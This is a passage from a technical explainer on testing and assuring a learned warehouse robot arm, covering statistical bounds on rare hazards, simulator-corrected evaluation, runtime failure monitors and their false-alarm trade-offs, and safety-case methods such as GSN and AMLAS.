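| Extra attempts under lamps | 2,400 | 600 | 600 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Testing every condition equally gives a poor bound because the most common condition gets too few attempts. Testing each condition in proportion to its expected frequency gives the best bound for 3,000 attempts, but only if the profile is right. If evening work doubles in December, the same results support a bound of only 2 events per 1,000. Another 600 attempts under the lamps would cover both profiles. They would take ten more hours, which may be easier than agreeing on how much evening work there will be.

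The profile itself has to come from site records. Dong and colleagues assume that their dataset reflects real use, but warn that training data often doesn't, because developers collect similar amounts of data for every category. The bottle arm's 400 demonstrations include no clear bottles, so a profile based on them would give clear bottles a probability of zero.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

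Fifty hours of real attempts may be practical for one version of the policy, but not for a new version every week. A simulator can run thousands of attempts overnight, but its success rate can't substitute for the real success rate, since a model that scored 97.65% in one simulator failed every trial in another.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, pairs each real trial with a simulated one that has the same object and starting position. In its simplest form, the estimate is

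(mean of the simulated results) + (mean of real minus simulated results over the pairs)

Suppose the bottle arm succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated attempts. The team also runs 50 pairs, in which the arm succeeds 80% of the time in reality and 88% in simulation (invented figures). The simulator overstated the success rate by 8 points on the pairs, so the team subtracts 8 points from the large run's rate, giving an estimate of 0.90 + (0.80 − 0.88) = 0.82. This is slightly above the 80% from the real attempts alone because the large run suggests that the 50 paired conditions were a little harder than average.

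On average, the correction cancels out the simulator's bias, however large it is. With enough simulated trials, the estimate has a variance of about Var(real − simulated)/n, where n is the number of pairs, compared with Var(real)/n for the real trials alone. Simulation therefore makes the estimate more precise only if the paired differences vary less than the real results do.

In the example, the real results have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the arm also succeeded in simulation every time it succeeded in reality, the two results would disagree in four pairs. The differences would have a variance of 0.07, and the typical error would fall from 5.7 to 3.8 points. If the simulated outcomes were independent of the real ones, the differences would have a variance of 0.27, and the typical error would rise to 7.3 points. The simulator would have the same success rate in both cases, so a supplier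 who reports only that simulated and real averages are close hasn't shown that the simulator is useful.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They took a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on the same task with the other objects. They scored each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task. Across 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, the scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 more simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval to a width of 0.16, from 0.187 with the real trials alone. The team estimates that using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for this precision by over 25%.

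For Physical Intelligence's π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. But when the team left out the hardest of four starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. π0 did well from the other three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. Running more simulated trials wouldn't have helped, because the mismatch between real and simulated results limits the precision.

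Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit in a paper whose main title is also *Beyond Binary Success*. The paper is about MetaFine, a test framework for delicate manipulation. They ran three sets of 20 real trials with π0.5 on a grasping task. The success rate ranged from 55% to 75% across the sets, compared with 65% in a larger sample. The standard deviation across the three sets was 11.5 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce. The same kind of correction as SureSim's reduced it to 2.6 points.

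That improvement was probably mostly luck, and three sets are too few to show otherwise. In the 60 pairs, real and simulated outcomes disagreed 19 times. The differences therefore had a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real results, so the simple correction should have made the estimates less precise. Even with the best possible weight on the simulator, the correction would have reduced the typical error by only about 5%.

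Both papers estimate success or progress. Simulation does much less to reduce the number of real trials needed when the outcome is rare harm. When a hazardous event happens in a real attempt, the simulator either produces one in the paired attempt or misses it, so the real rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of missed events. Only real trials can bound the rate of missed events, and if none occurs in n pairs, the upper bound is again about 3/n. To show that the simulator misses fewer than 1 event per 1,000 attempts, the warehouse would need 2,995 pairs, as many real attempts as it would need without a simulator. Simulated violation rates also barely correlated with real ones in the ManiGuard results described earlier, which is another reason not to assume that missed events are rare.

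### Betting on simulators and choosing real trials

A simulator that is wrong on average may still help predict whether the next real result will be above or below the running average. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) builds an estimate from this idea. Before each real trial, a program uses simulated results to bet on which it will be, with larger stakes for more confident predictions. Each stake then becomes that trial's weight in the average, so equal stakes give the ordinary average. In the practical version, the program keeps a collection of randomised simulators and relies more on those that have predicted well.

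Their first theorem states when this is more accurate than the ordinary average of n real trials:

σ²/n − Σ w_t² σ_t² > (Σ w_t β(w_t))²

Here w_t is the share of the total stake on trial t, σ² is the variance of a single real result, σ_t² is that variance given the stake, and β(w_t) is how far results with that weight tend to lie from the true average. The left side is the gain in precision, and the right side is the error added by any bias. If the variance is the same for every stake, equal weights are the most precise, so betting can't help. If large stakes tend to coincide with good results, the estimate is too high.

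Such weights need particular care for hazardous events. If the program gave a small weight to the one attempt in which a bottle fell, that event would barely affect the average. The theorem also describes the typical size of the error, so it doesn't provide an upper bound to compare with the warehouse's limit. The method is better suited to everyday performance measures such as the pick-and-place accuracy of a real arm, one of the examples to which Mahboob and colleagues applied it.

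Choosing trial conditions more carefully can also reduce the number of real trials needed. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, and the table's height and the camera's viewpoint across three settings each. They ran 2,331 real trials over three tasks to get a full set of results to check their method against. Their program starts with a few random trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the policy's score, with a margin of uncertainty, for every untested combination. It then chooses the trial that should reduce the uncertainty most, updates the model with the result, and repeats. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random choice.

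The output is a map of where the policy does well or badly. The warehouse could use 100 real attempts to map how the gap between the arm's elbow and the neighbouring bottle varies across the shelf, then move the crate or fit a guard where the gap is smallest. The map's predictions for untested combinations assume that performance changes fairly smoothly between them, and an arm that fails only when a reflection falls on one particular spot breaks that assumption. As in a targeted search, the share of the chosen trials that fail isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use. The warehouse therefore still has to run the 2,995 random attempts afterwards to bound that rate.

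### Rates too low to test

The managers started with an injury limit of one cut needing treatment per million attempts. Testing that directly would take 3 million attempts without a cut. At 1,000 bottles a day, that is 3,000 working days, or about 12 years, with people standing beside the arm throughout.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that some safety-critical software requires. By the calculation above, a system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, a typical target for critical aircraft functions, would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

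Large fleets weaken this argument for intermediate failure rates. A company with 1,000 identical arms, each moving 1,000 bottles a day, would record 3 million attempts in three days. But people would be exposed to the risk while that evidence accumulated, and the arms would share any fault in the policy. Updating the policy would also restart the count unless someone could show that the old record still applied.

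The usual reply is that testing doesn't have to provide all the evidence. The managers avoided the 12-year test by working back from the injury limit to a limit on hazardous events. Trials have to support only the second limit. Site observations can show how often somebody is close enough to be hurt, and injury records can show how often that leads to a cut. Dong and colleagues do the same more formally, using a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine into an accident, to set a target for each part.

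Multiplying such figures is safe only if the failures are independent or if each figure allows for the others. Suppose the policy swings the arm towards a person once in 1,000 attempts and the scanner misses a person once in 10,000 (invented figures). If these failures are independent, the arm hits someone once in 10 million attempts. If a dip in the supply voltage can disturb both the policy's computer and the scanner, the true rate could be much higher, and testing each part separately would not reveal it.

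Evidence gathered before the trials can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose bench tests of the gripper and records of earlier versions justify 80% confidence that the arm's true rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The most cautious interpretation is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. The odds in favour of the lower rate then start at 4 to 1, and under Bayes' rule each attempt without an event multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999. After 1,731 such attempts, the odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The original test needed 2,995 attempts.

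The saving depends on the 80% confidence from earlier evidence. If that evidence justified only 50% confidence, the same calculation would require 3,270 attempts. That is more than in the original test, but it would support the stronger conclusion that there is a 95% probability this particular arm meets the claim. Dong and colleagues warn that such prior knowledge is hard to gather for machine learning, because the models lack robustness and can receive an enormous range of inputs. For the bottle arm, the bench tests of the gripper would remain valid after retraining, but the records of earlier versions would count only to the extent that the engineers could show that the new policy behaves like the old ones.

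## What tests leave uncovered and how monitoring helps

Even if the bottle arm completes 2,995 attempts without a hazardous event, the result applies only to conditions like those the testers sampled. Real use can combine familiar factors in ways nobody tested, introduce factors nobody listed, or involve a different mix of work from the one the testers assumed. People can also change how they behave because the robot is there.

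### Which gaps more trials can close

Suppose testers choose seven factors with five settings each. Trying all 78,125 combinations once would take 54 days at a minute per trial. The arm might cope with wet bottles, worn gripper pads and the outermost row of the shelf one at a time, but drop a wet bottle in the outermost row when the pads are worn. More trials can largely close this gap. Random trials in which conditions occur as often as they do in real use put a limit on the estimated total risk from all combinations, including those that never came up, although they reveal little about any single rare one.

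Unlisted factors are harder to deal with. Suppose a supplier hangs paper tags round the necks of its bottles for a promotion, and a tag snags on the gripper as it opens. Another 10,000 trials with plain bottles wouldn't reveal the problem, and trials with the site's own deliveries would reveal it only if they were still running when the tagged bottles arrived. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a real case at the car-parts maker ZhaoFeng Mechanical, where about a dozen humanoid robots handle parts. Success rates above 95% were feasible in the laboratory, but because of oil on the floor, moving staff and changing light, the training data had to be continually refined to keep the factory rate above 98%.

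The mix of work can change after the tests. If a new contract raises the share of clear bottles from 10% to 40%, the old results remain valid for each type of bottle, and the team can reweight them and run extra attempts with clear ones. Trials can therefore close this gap once someone notices the change. Noticing it may require records of more than light and glass. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* extends the operating domain to a "site envelope" that also includes workflow rules, network quality and the number of people nearby.

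Trials before deployment can't close the last gap. While the arm is new, staff keep their distance. Two months later they have learned that it stops for them, so they reach across the shelf without waiting, or push bottles along to make room just as the arm sets one down. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that fixed safety thresholds are not enough for long-term use, because people and robots adapt to each other. The warehouse can learn about such habits only by watching people work beside the installed arm.

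### Measuring coverage

Suppliers sometimes report the percentage of a parameter grid that their tests covered. This number depends mostly on how they drew the grid. With five settings for each of the seven factors, about 30 well-chosen conditions can include every pair of settings, which is 100% of pairs but only 0.04% of combinations. Three thousand random trials cover at most 3.8% of the combinations. If the testers divide each factor into ten settings, the same trials cover at most 0.03%, although the evidence hasn't changed. The percentage also gives equal weight to a combination that occurs once a decade and a common one such as green bottles in daylight, and it leaves out any factor that the testers didn't list.

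The rate at which new kinds of failure appear is a better sign. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates it from the kinds seen so far:

chance that the next attempt fails in a new way ≈ (kinds of failure seen exactly once) / (number of attempts)

Suppose 3,000 attempts produce 40 failures of nine kinds, nearly all harmless, and four of the kinds occurred only once (invented figures). The estimated chance that the next attempt fails in a way not yet seen is 4/3,000, or about 1.3 per 1,000 attempts. If most of these unseen failures turned out to be hazardous, they could exceed the limit of 1 per 1,000 by themselves. The testers should define the kinds beforehand, because merging two rare ones afterwards makes the estimate look better.

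The warehouse can also log the light, the camera angle and the bottle's diameter on every attempt, and count the attempts in which any of these falls outside the range covered by the trials. If 30 of 10,000 attempts do, the trials provide no direct evidence about 0.3% of the work. If 10 of those 30 attempts led to a hazardous event, they alone would reach the limit.

A third sign is whether the testers can predict failures. Before the arm's first month on site, they write down how and where they expect it to fail. If 18 of the first 20 failures are on the list, the testers understand the arm fairly well. If only five are, the tests missed something important, however high the success rate. Ando proposes checking measures of readiness in a similar way, by recording them at the start of a pilot and seeing whether they predict later interventions and breakdowns.

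### What a change does to old evidence

Retraining can change any part of a policy's behaviour, because every weight can affect every movement. Fifty new demonstrations with clear bottles might fix the arm's grip on clear glass but make it worse at placing green bottles. The earlier trials tested the old policy, so their results may not hold for the new one. Replacing a camera doesn't change the weights, but it can change the policy's input through different colours, lens distortion or delay. The table shows what each change would mean for the bottle arm.

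| Change | Evidence that still holds | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Scanner stopping times, gripper bench tests, site measurements | Sensitivity, perturbed trials, searches, random attempts, monitor calibration |
| Overhead camera of the same model | Everything, if the new camera is within the tested range | Check of aim, colour and delay |
| Overhead camera of another model | Scanner and gripper tests, measurements of friction and work mix | Sensitivity, camera and lighting trials, searches, random attempts, monitor calibration |
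| New gripper pads | Scanner tests, sensitivity to recorded images | Grip tests, trials with wet and heavy bottles, random attempts |
| More clear bottles | All results, once reweighted | Extra attempts with clear bottles |

Engineers can start with a quick comparison of the commands that the old and new policies produce from the same recorded images. Large differences show where to test first. Similar commands don't show that the policies are equally safe, because small errors can grow once the arm moves, and a short run on the real arm doesn't show it either. The warehouse therefore needs another 50 hours of attempts after each retraining, so it makes sense to combine several improvements in one update and to keep the old version ready to reinstall.

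### How monitors detect trouble

A runtime monitor can restrict the arm to conditions for which there is evidence. A light sensor and a regular check of the camera's aim may be enough to monitor the listed factors, but unlisted factors need a more general signal.

One such signal is an anomaly score, which measures how far each new camera image lies from the training data, as RoboART did for edited images. It might react to a paper tag that nobody had thought of. But policies often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) tested monitors on a simulated box-closing task. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of trials, and three monitors of this type raised an alarm in every successful trial.

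A consistency check compares the policy's successive plans instead. The bottle arm's policy predicts 16 commands and the arm executes eight, so the next chunk contains a second prediction of the eight that remain. If the two predictions keep disagreeing, the policy is behaving erratically. Agia's version, STAC, draws a batch of chunks each time, because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two different single chunks by chance. It measures the distance D between the two batches' distributions and adds up the distances since the attempt began:

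η = D_1 + D_2 + … + D_j

where j is the number of comparisons so far. The monitor raises an alarm when η passes a threshold.

STAC can't detect when a policy puts the bottle in the wrong place if its planned actions stay consistent. Agia's full monitor, Sentinel, also sends video of the attempt to a general vision-language model, GPT-4o, to check whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, by which time the bottle arm would be most of the way through its 20-second attempt.

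### What the threshold guarantees

Many monitors set their threshold by conformal prediction, which here needs only successful trials. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest score from each of 19 successful trials and sets the threshold at the highest of those 19 scores. If a twentieth successful trial comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the top score, so the chance of a false alarm in the new trial is at most 1 in 20.

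The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 trials the team might have run. About one set in ten gives a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 11%. The guarantee also requires new trials to resemble the old ones, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that changes in the surroundings or in operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors can break this condition.

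Above all, the guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, because the calculation uses no failed trials. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia states that guaranteeing detection would require failed trials as well.

Adding perturbed trials to a monitor's data can help it detect failures when conditions change. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST* for a monitor that reads a policy's internal state. The added trials had clutter, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions. On a real arm running π0, the monitor's F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 on average over nine thresholds. But more than half of the test trials failed, so a monitor that raised an alarm in every trial would have scored 0.73.

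Some monitors adjust their own threshold to keep the alarm rate constant, so they can also adjust to a lasting fault. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that for one common type, a fault that permanently raises the score by δ causes only about δ/η extra alarms in total, where η is the size of the threshold's adjustment step. If worn gripper pads raise the bottle arm's score by 0.5 and the step is 0.1, staff get about five extra alarms. After that the alarm rate returns to normal, although the pads are still worn. A fixed threshold avoids this but gives more false alarms when conditions drift harmlessly.

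### Results on real robots

Agia calibrated STAC on ten successful trials, then tested Sentinel on a robot pushing a chair under a table. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues tested a monitor called MIND on a real robot running π0.5 (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026). MIND splits the policy's internal activity into features with checkable meanings, such as "the gripper is about to close", so it can also report what seems to have gone wrong.

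| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sentinel (alarm from either) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| MIND | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 |

These samples are small, so a monitor that misses one in four failures could still detect ten out of ten. In Agia's simulated tests, the detection rate also depended strongly on the type of failure. STAC detected 99% of failures in box closing, with false alarms in 6% of successes, but only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed without behaving erratically. Adding the video model raised that 44% to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7%.

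Agia counts a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any point in the attempt, which may be after the damage is done. Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them. MIND's alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. That would be enough time to stop lifting a bottle that starts to slip, but a bottle knocked off a waist-high shelf reaches the floor in under half a second.

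Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, correct the robot's movements instead of only raising an alarm. Their monitor scores each planned movement on whether the camera can see the object, whether the image looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. One network combines these into a number h, which is negative when the movement looks unsafe. Another network estimates the lowest value that h will reach in the rest of the attempt:

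Q_t = min(h_t, γ Q_{t+1})

where γ is a discount factor that reduces the influence of distant moments. If Q is negative, the monitor changes the movement in small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative or it has taken ten steps. To collect failures without breaking anything, Ahmed and Begum built a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs and ran about 500 perturbed trials per task, of which about 40% failed.

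On the real arm, success rose from 25% to 100% on one task and from 20% to 100% on another, with 50 trials per condition. (The 25% must be approximate, since a quarter of 50 is not a whole number.) Even after 50 successes in 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. On held-out data, the monitor passed 0.84% of unsafe moments as safe and flagged 1.58% of safe ones as unsafe. At that false alarm rate, the bottle arm's 400 commands would produce about six false alarms per bottle, although they would probably cluster in a few attempts.

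The results apply to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations. Beyond that, the monitor's predictions become unreliable. Even within that range, the simulated copy predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality, so the monitor may overestimate the chance of success near contact, where a bottle is most likely to slip. The monitor also works only with policies that always give the same movement for the same observation.

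A related method gave smaller gains. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, added recovery movements to two diffusion policies. On a real arm in uncluttered scenes, one policy's success rate rose from about 60% to 86%. They call their aim an "execution guarantee", but this means only that the policy reaches its own best success rate, and a policy at that rate can still fail often.

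### Guardrails and their costs

Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that robots built on large pretrained models need safety modules outside the model. Safety training can't block a movement when the model itself is wrong. A single external check covers only one kind of danger. A collision filter, for example, wouldn't stop a robot from putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They propose monitors that feed two gates. A decision gate can reject a plan before the robot starts, and an action gate limits every command before it reaches the motors. Neither gate should share weights or, as far as possible, training data with the policy.

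The proposal rests on argument and examples, not on measured accident rates. The case for a gate that the policy can't bypass is strong, and the bottle arm's scanner already works this way. The independence of learned monitors is more doubtful. Kim, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models from different suppliers may fail together because they learned from similar data. In one of Ahmed and Begum's tests, five copies of a policy trained from different random starts tended to output the same wrong movement, and disagreement between them predicted failure hardly better than chance.

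False alarms are the most predictable drawback of monitoring. Suppose the bottle arm, unmonitored, would have one hazardous event in every 1,000 attempts, and a monitor catches 90% of these events but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other attempts (invented figures). At 1,000 bottles a day, staff would see about 50 false alarms and one real one daily. They would soon learn to press "resume" without looking, and each alarm would also bring a person within the arm's reach. Using several strict monitors makes this worse, because each adds its own stops.

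Designers of a monitor can accept more false alarms to miss fewer failures, or the reverse. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses one score for unfamiliar observations and another for uncertain actions. Raising an alarm only when both scores passed their thresholds gave far fewer false alarms than raising one when either did, and still predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm on either score gives earlier warnings and misses fewer failures. The paper suggests this option where failures could hurt people or damage expensive items, which is sound advice only if stopping the robot is safe.

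Stopping is often unsafe. Kim, Chen and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. In their design, the action gate would keep the pan a metre from the child, although 30 centimetres would be enough to avoid a collision, and the robot would slow down and set the pan down somewhere further away. The bottle arm needs a planned response for each stage of its task. Before it grasps a bottle, it can stop. While holding a bottle in the air, it should keep its grip and, if the way is clear, lower the bottle back into the crate. Halfway through a release, closing the gripper again could tip the bottle over, so finishing the release may be safer.

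Testers should run the trials with the monitor switched on. Suppose the arm alone would cause 3 hazardous events per 1,000 attempts and the monitor prevents 90% of them, reducing the rate to 0.3 per 1,000. Confirming the 90% separately would require the monitor to prevent at least 29 failures without missing any, and the arm would need about 9,700 attempts to produce that many. Testing the arm and monitor together against the limit takes fewer attempts, even under the plan that allows three events.

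### Supervised deployment as evidence

In a supervised deployment, the robot does real work while an operator watches and can take over. Only this kind of evidence includes the site's unlisted factors, its actual mix of work and the habits of its staff. The operator also limits harm while evidence is collected.

Published intervention rates show how much work supervision can involve. *Habilis-β* (2026), which describes a model from Tommoro Robotics, reports one-hour runs in which a humanoid repeated a logistics task without the careful resets of ordinary trials. Tommoro's model needed an intervention every 137 seconds on average, or about 26 an hour, while π0.5 needed one every 46 seconds, or about 78 an hour. According to the paper, this problem doesn't show up in single trials because it comes from small errors in one cycle changing the starting conditions of the next.

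Even constant supervision doesn't prevent every failure. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator watched all 1,009 attempts at three real tasks, and the operator and robot together completed 98% of the attempts. Mistakes the operator couldn't correct, such as knocking an object off the table, counted as failures.

Factory operators mostly publish success rates. ZhaoFeng's robots have worked for about 1,000 hours and produced more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoid improved from 90.2% to 98% in four months at feeding nuts to a car production line, where people achieve about 99%. It adds that the number of interventions and the time needed to fix errors are unknown. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that two Figure robots loaded more than 90,000 parts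 in 1,250 hours in a pilot at BMW. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives figures of more than 99% correct placement and no interventions per shift, but these are targets, not measured rates. The site also had extra barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, so the pilot is weak evidence about robots working beside people.

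Amazon's records for a robot that packs items into fabric shelves are closer to what a safety case needs. For *Stow* (2025), people labelled each of 100,000 warehouse attempts as a success, an unproductive cycle (the item stayed safely in the gripper), an item dropped on the floor, or damage.

The bottle arm's managers would also have to decide how to count the operator's interventions. Suppose that in its first 20,000 supervised attempts the arm knocks over two bottles and the operator intervenes 30 times (invented figures). Counting only the fallen bottles gives 0.1 hazardous events per 1,000 attempts. If recordings show that eight of the interventions prevented a fall, the rate without the operator would have been 0.5, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.85. If nobody can tell which interventions prevented a fall and all 30 are counted, the rate is 1.6, which is over the limit. The managers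 should therefore save the camera images and joint readings from the seconds before every intervention.

In their survey of robot manipulation, Kim and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of time steps with an active intervention, and warn that it depends heavily on the monitor's threshold. A stricter threshold raises the rate even if the policy stays the same. Retraining during the deployment also mixes different policies in one record. In *ARMADA* (2025), the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining. This shows that the system improved, but only the attempts since the last retraining are direct evidence about the final policy.

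When the operator leaves, staff may behave differently again, so the logging has to continue. Kim recommends tracking the success rate over the last 100 attempts, with a warning if it falls by 5% and a critical alert at 10%. These alerts would quickly reveal a bent camera mount. But if hazardous events rose from 1 to 10 per 1,000 attempts, the success rate might fall by only about one percentage point, too little to trigger the warning. The warehouse should therefore count hazardous events separately and keep recording near misses, such as a shrinking gap between the arm's elbow and the neighbouring bottle.

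## Building and checking the safety argument

The warehouse managers now have sensitivity measurements, perturbed trials, search results, 2,995 attempts without a hazardous event, monitor tests and site logs for the bottle arm. Someone still has to show how these results together justify letting the arm work near people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* draws a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step in the argument that an aircraft is safe.

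### Two ways to write an argument down

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Tim Kelly developed it in 1998. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe its six elements, illustrated here with the bottle arm:

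- A goal is a claim, such as "the arm puts bottles down safely".
- A strategy explains how a goal divides into smaller ones, for example by taking each hazard in turn.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as the log of a set of trials.
- Context fixes what the words in a goal mean, for example by pointing to the written operating domain.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, such as that staff never unplug the scanner.
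- A justification explains why a claim or a strategy is acceptable.

The other common form is claims-arguments-evidence (CAE). *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists five types of step that engineers use in CAE: making a vague claim precise, dividing a claim into parts, calculating one value from others, attaching evidence directly to a claim, and substituting a claim about one object for a claim about an equivalent one. Substitution needs the most care in robotics. For example, a team that tests a simulated arm and draws a conclusion about the real one has to show that the two are equivalent in the respects that matter.

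### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York method mentioned earlier, gives engineers a six-stage process for deciding what to claim about a neural network, which neither notation provides. Each stage has a GSN pattern for them to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on software that detects stop signs in a car's camera images.

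1. Scoping. Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role, then give the component its share of the safety requirements. In the example, the software must correctly detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames.
2. Requirements. They translate these into measurable requirements for the model, at least one of them for performance and one for robustness. The performance requirement is a score of at least 0.90 on a scale that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. The robustness requirement is the same score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, brightness, obstruction and damage to the sign.
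3. Data. The team checks that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Completeness here means having images of every viable combination of those conditions, of which there could be up to 1,728. The example had too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones.
4. Learning. Developers train several models, record their decisions and compare the models on internal test data. Perturbed trials that engineers use to improve a policy belong in this stage.
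5. Verification. The chosen model faces data that its developers have never seen, in tests independent of the development team. This is where perturbed trials become evidence for the safety case.
6. Deployment. The team installs the model on its final hardware, repeats the tests and sets up monitoring. The car's computer needs a version with less precise weights, which may perform worse.

For the bottle arm, the third stage would have shown, before training, that none of the 400 demonstrations included clear bottles or lamp light.

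The verification data in AMLAS deliberately include many difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. As with a targeted search, the share of failures on such data isn't the failure rate in use. The bottle arm therefore also needs its 2,995 random attempts to estimate that rate.

Paterson and colleagues show how a robustness curve can support a claim. In an illustrative plot, the detection score drops below 0.90 once simulated fog passes a level of 0.5. The software meets its requirement only if real fog stays below that level, so someone has to work out how the simulated scale corresponds to fog on real roads. Mathematical proofs that small changes to an image won't change a network's output have a similar weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues think these proofs give little confidence, because the permitted size of the change is arbitrary and nobody can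 list all the images the network will be given.

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and for perception and prediction tasks. The bottle arm's policy also learned from examples, but it produces movements, and scores for single images cannot show whether a bottle will fall.

### What changes for policies trained in simulators

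Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS for reinforcement learning and applied the result, AMLAS-RL, to their simulated delivery vehicle. A reinforcement learning policy generates its own training data by acting, usually in a simulator, so there is no fixed data set to check. The third stage instead checks that the simulator's physics matches the real system, that its situations cover the operating environment, and that its sensor readings resemble those of the deployed robot.

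Instead of data sets, this stage produces three separate plans for training, the developers' own tests and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they build the policy. In the last stage, the log of faulty behaviour must record whole sequences of states, because the cause of a collision may occur many steps earlier.

The table gives the vehicle's results.

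| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | – | At least 60% | No more than 20 in any mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but not when it starts near the obstacle, and they recommend returning to the third stage. The targeted test was clearly worthwhile, but the general results are weaker than they look. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% could easily score 60.2% in 1,000 trials. An average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones doesn't show that every mission stayed within 20, and many may have exceeded it. The paper's printed formulas for a further mathematical check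 also swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The reported results look right, so this is probably a slip in the text, but a second reader should check any safety argument for mistakes like this.

Imrie and colleagues leave physical robots to future work, so their example doesn't show how to argue from simulated results to real ones. The bottle arm's team can still adopt the hidden verification plan and the log of sequences, even though the arm's policy was trained on real demonstrations.

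### Argument patterns for VLA-based driving

The closest published work to a safety argument for a VLA-controlled arm is *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), which presents two GSN patterns for cars that accept instructions from their users. One is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by traffic situation, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes or reversing. The team applied them to SimLingo, a VLA that drives in a simulator.

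The pairing is worth copying because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but be useless. Similarly, a robot arm could avoid dropping bottles by never picking one up.

Most of the rest does not carry over to manipulation. In the driving patterns, the danger comes from an instruction that doesn't suit the traffic. The bottle arm always receives the same harmless instruction, and the danger comes from how it grips, carries and releases the glass. A pattern for manipulation would need to divide the claim by stage of the task and cover friction, contact and objects that fall after the arm has let go. It would also need a claim about what happens to the object in the gripper when the robot stops itself partway through the task.

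SimLingo's safety argument is also explicitly limited to the simulator, so even a complete version would only show that the system is safe in simulation. Yu and colleagues leave robustness to ambiguous or hostile wording to future work.

### The bottle arm's argument

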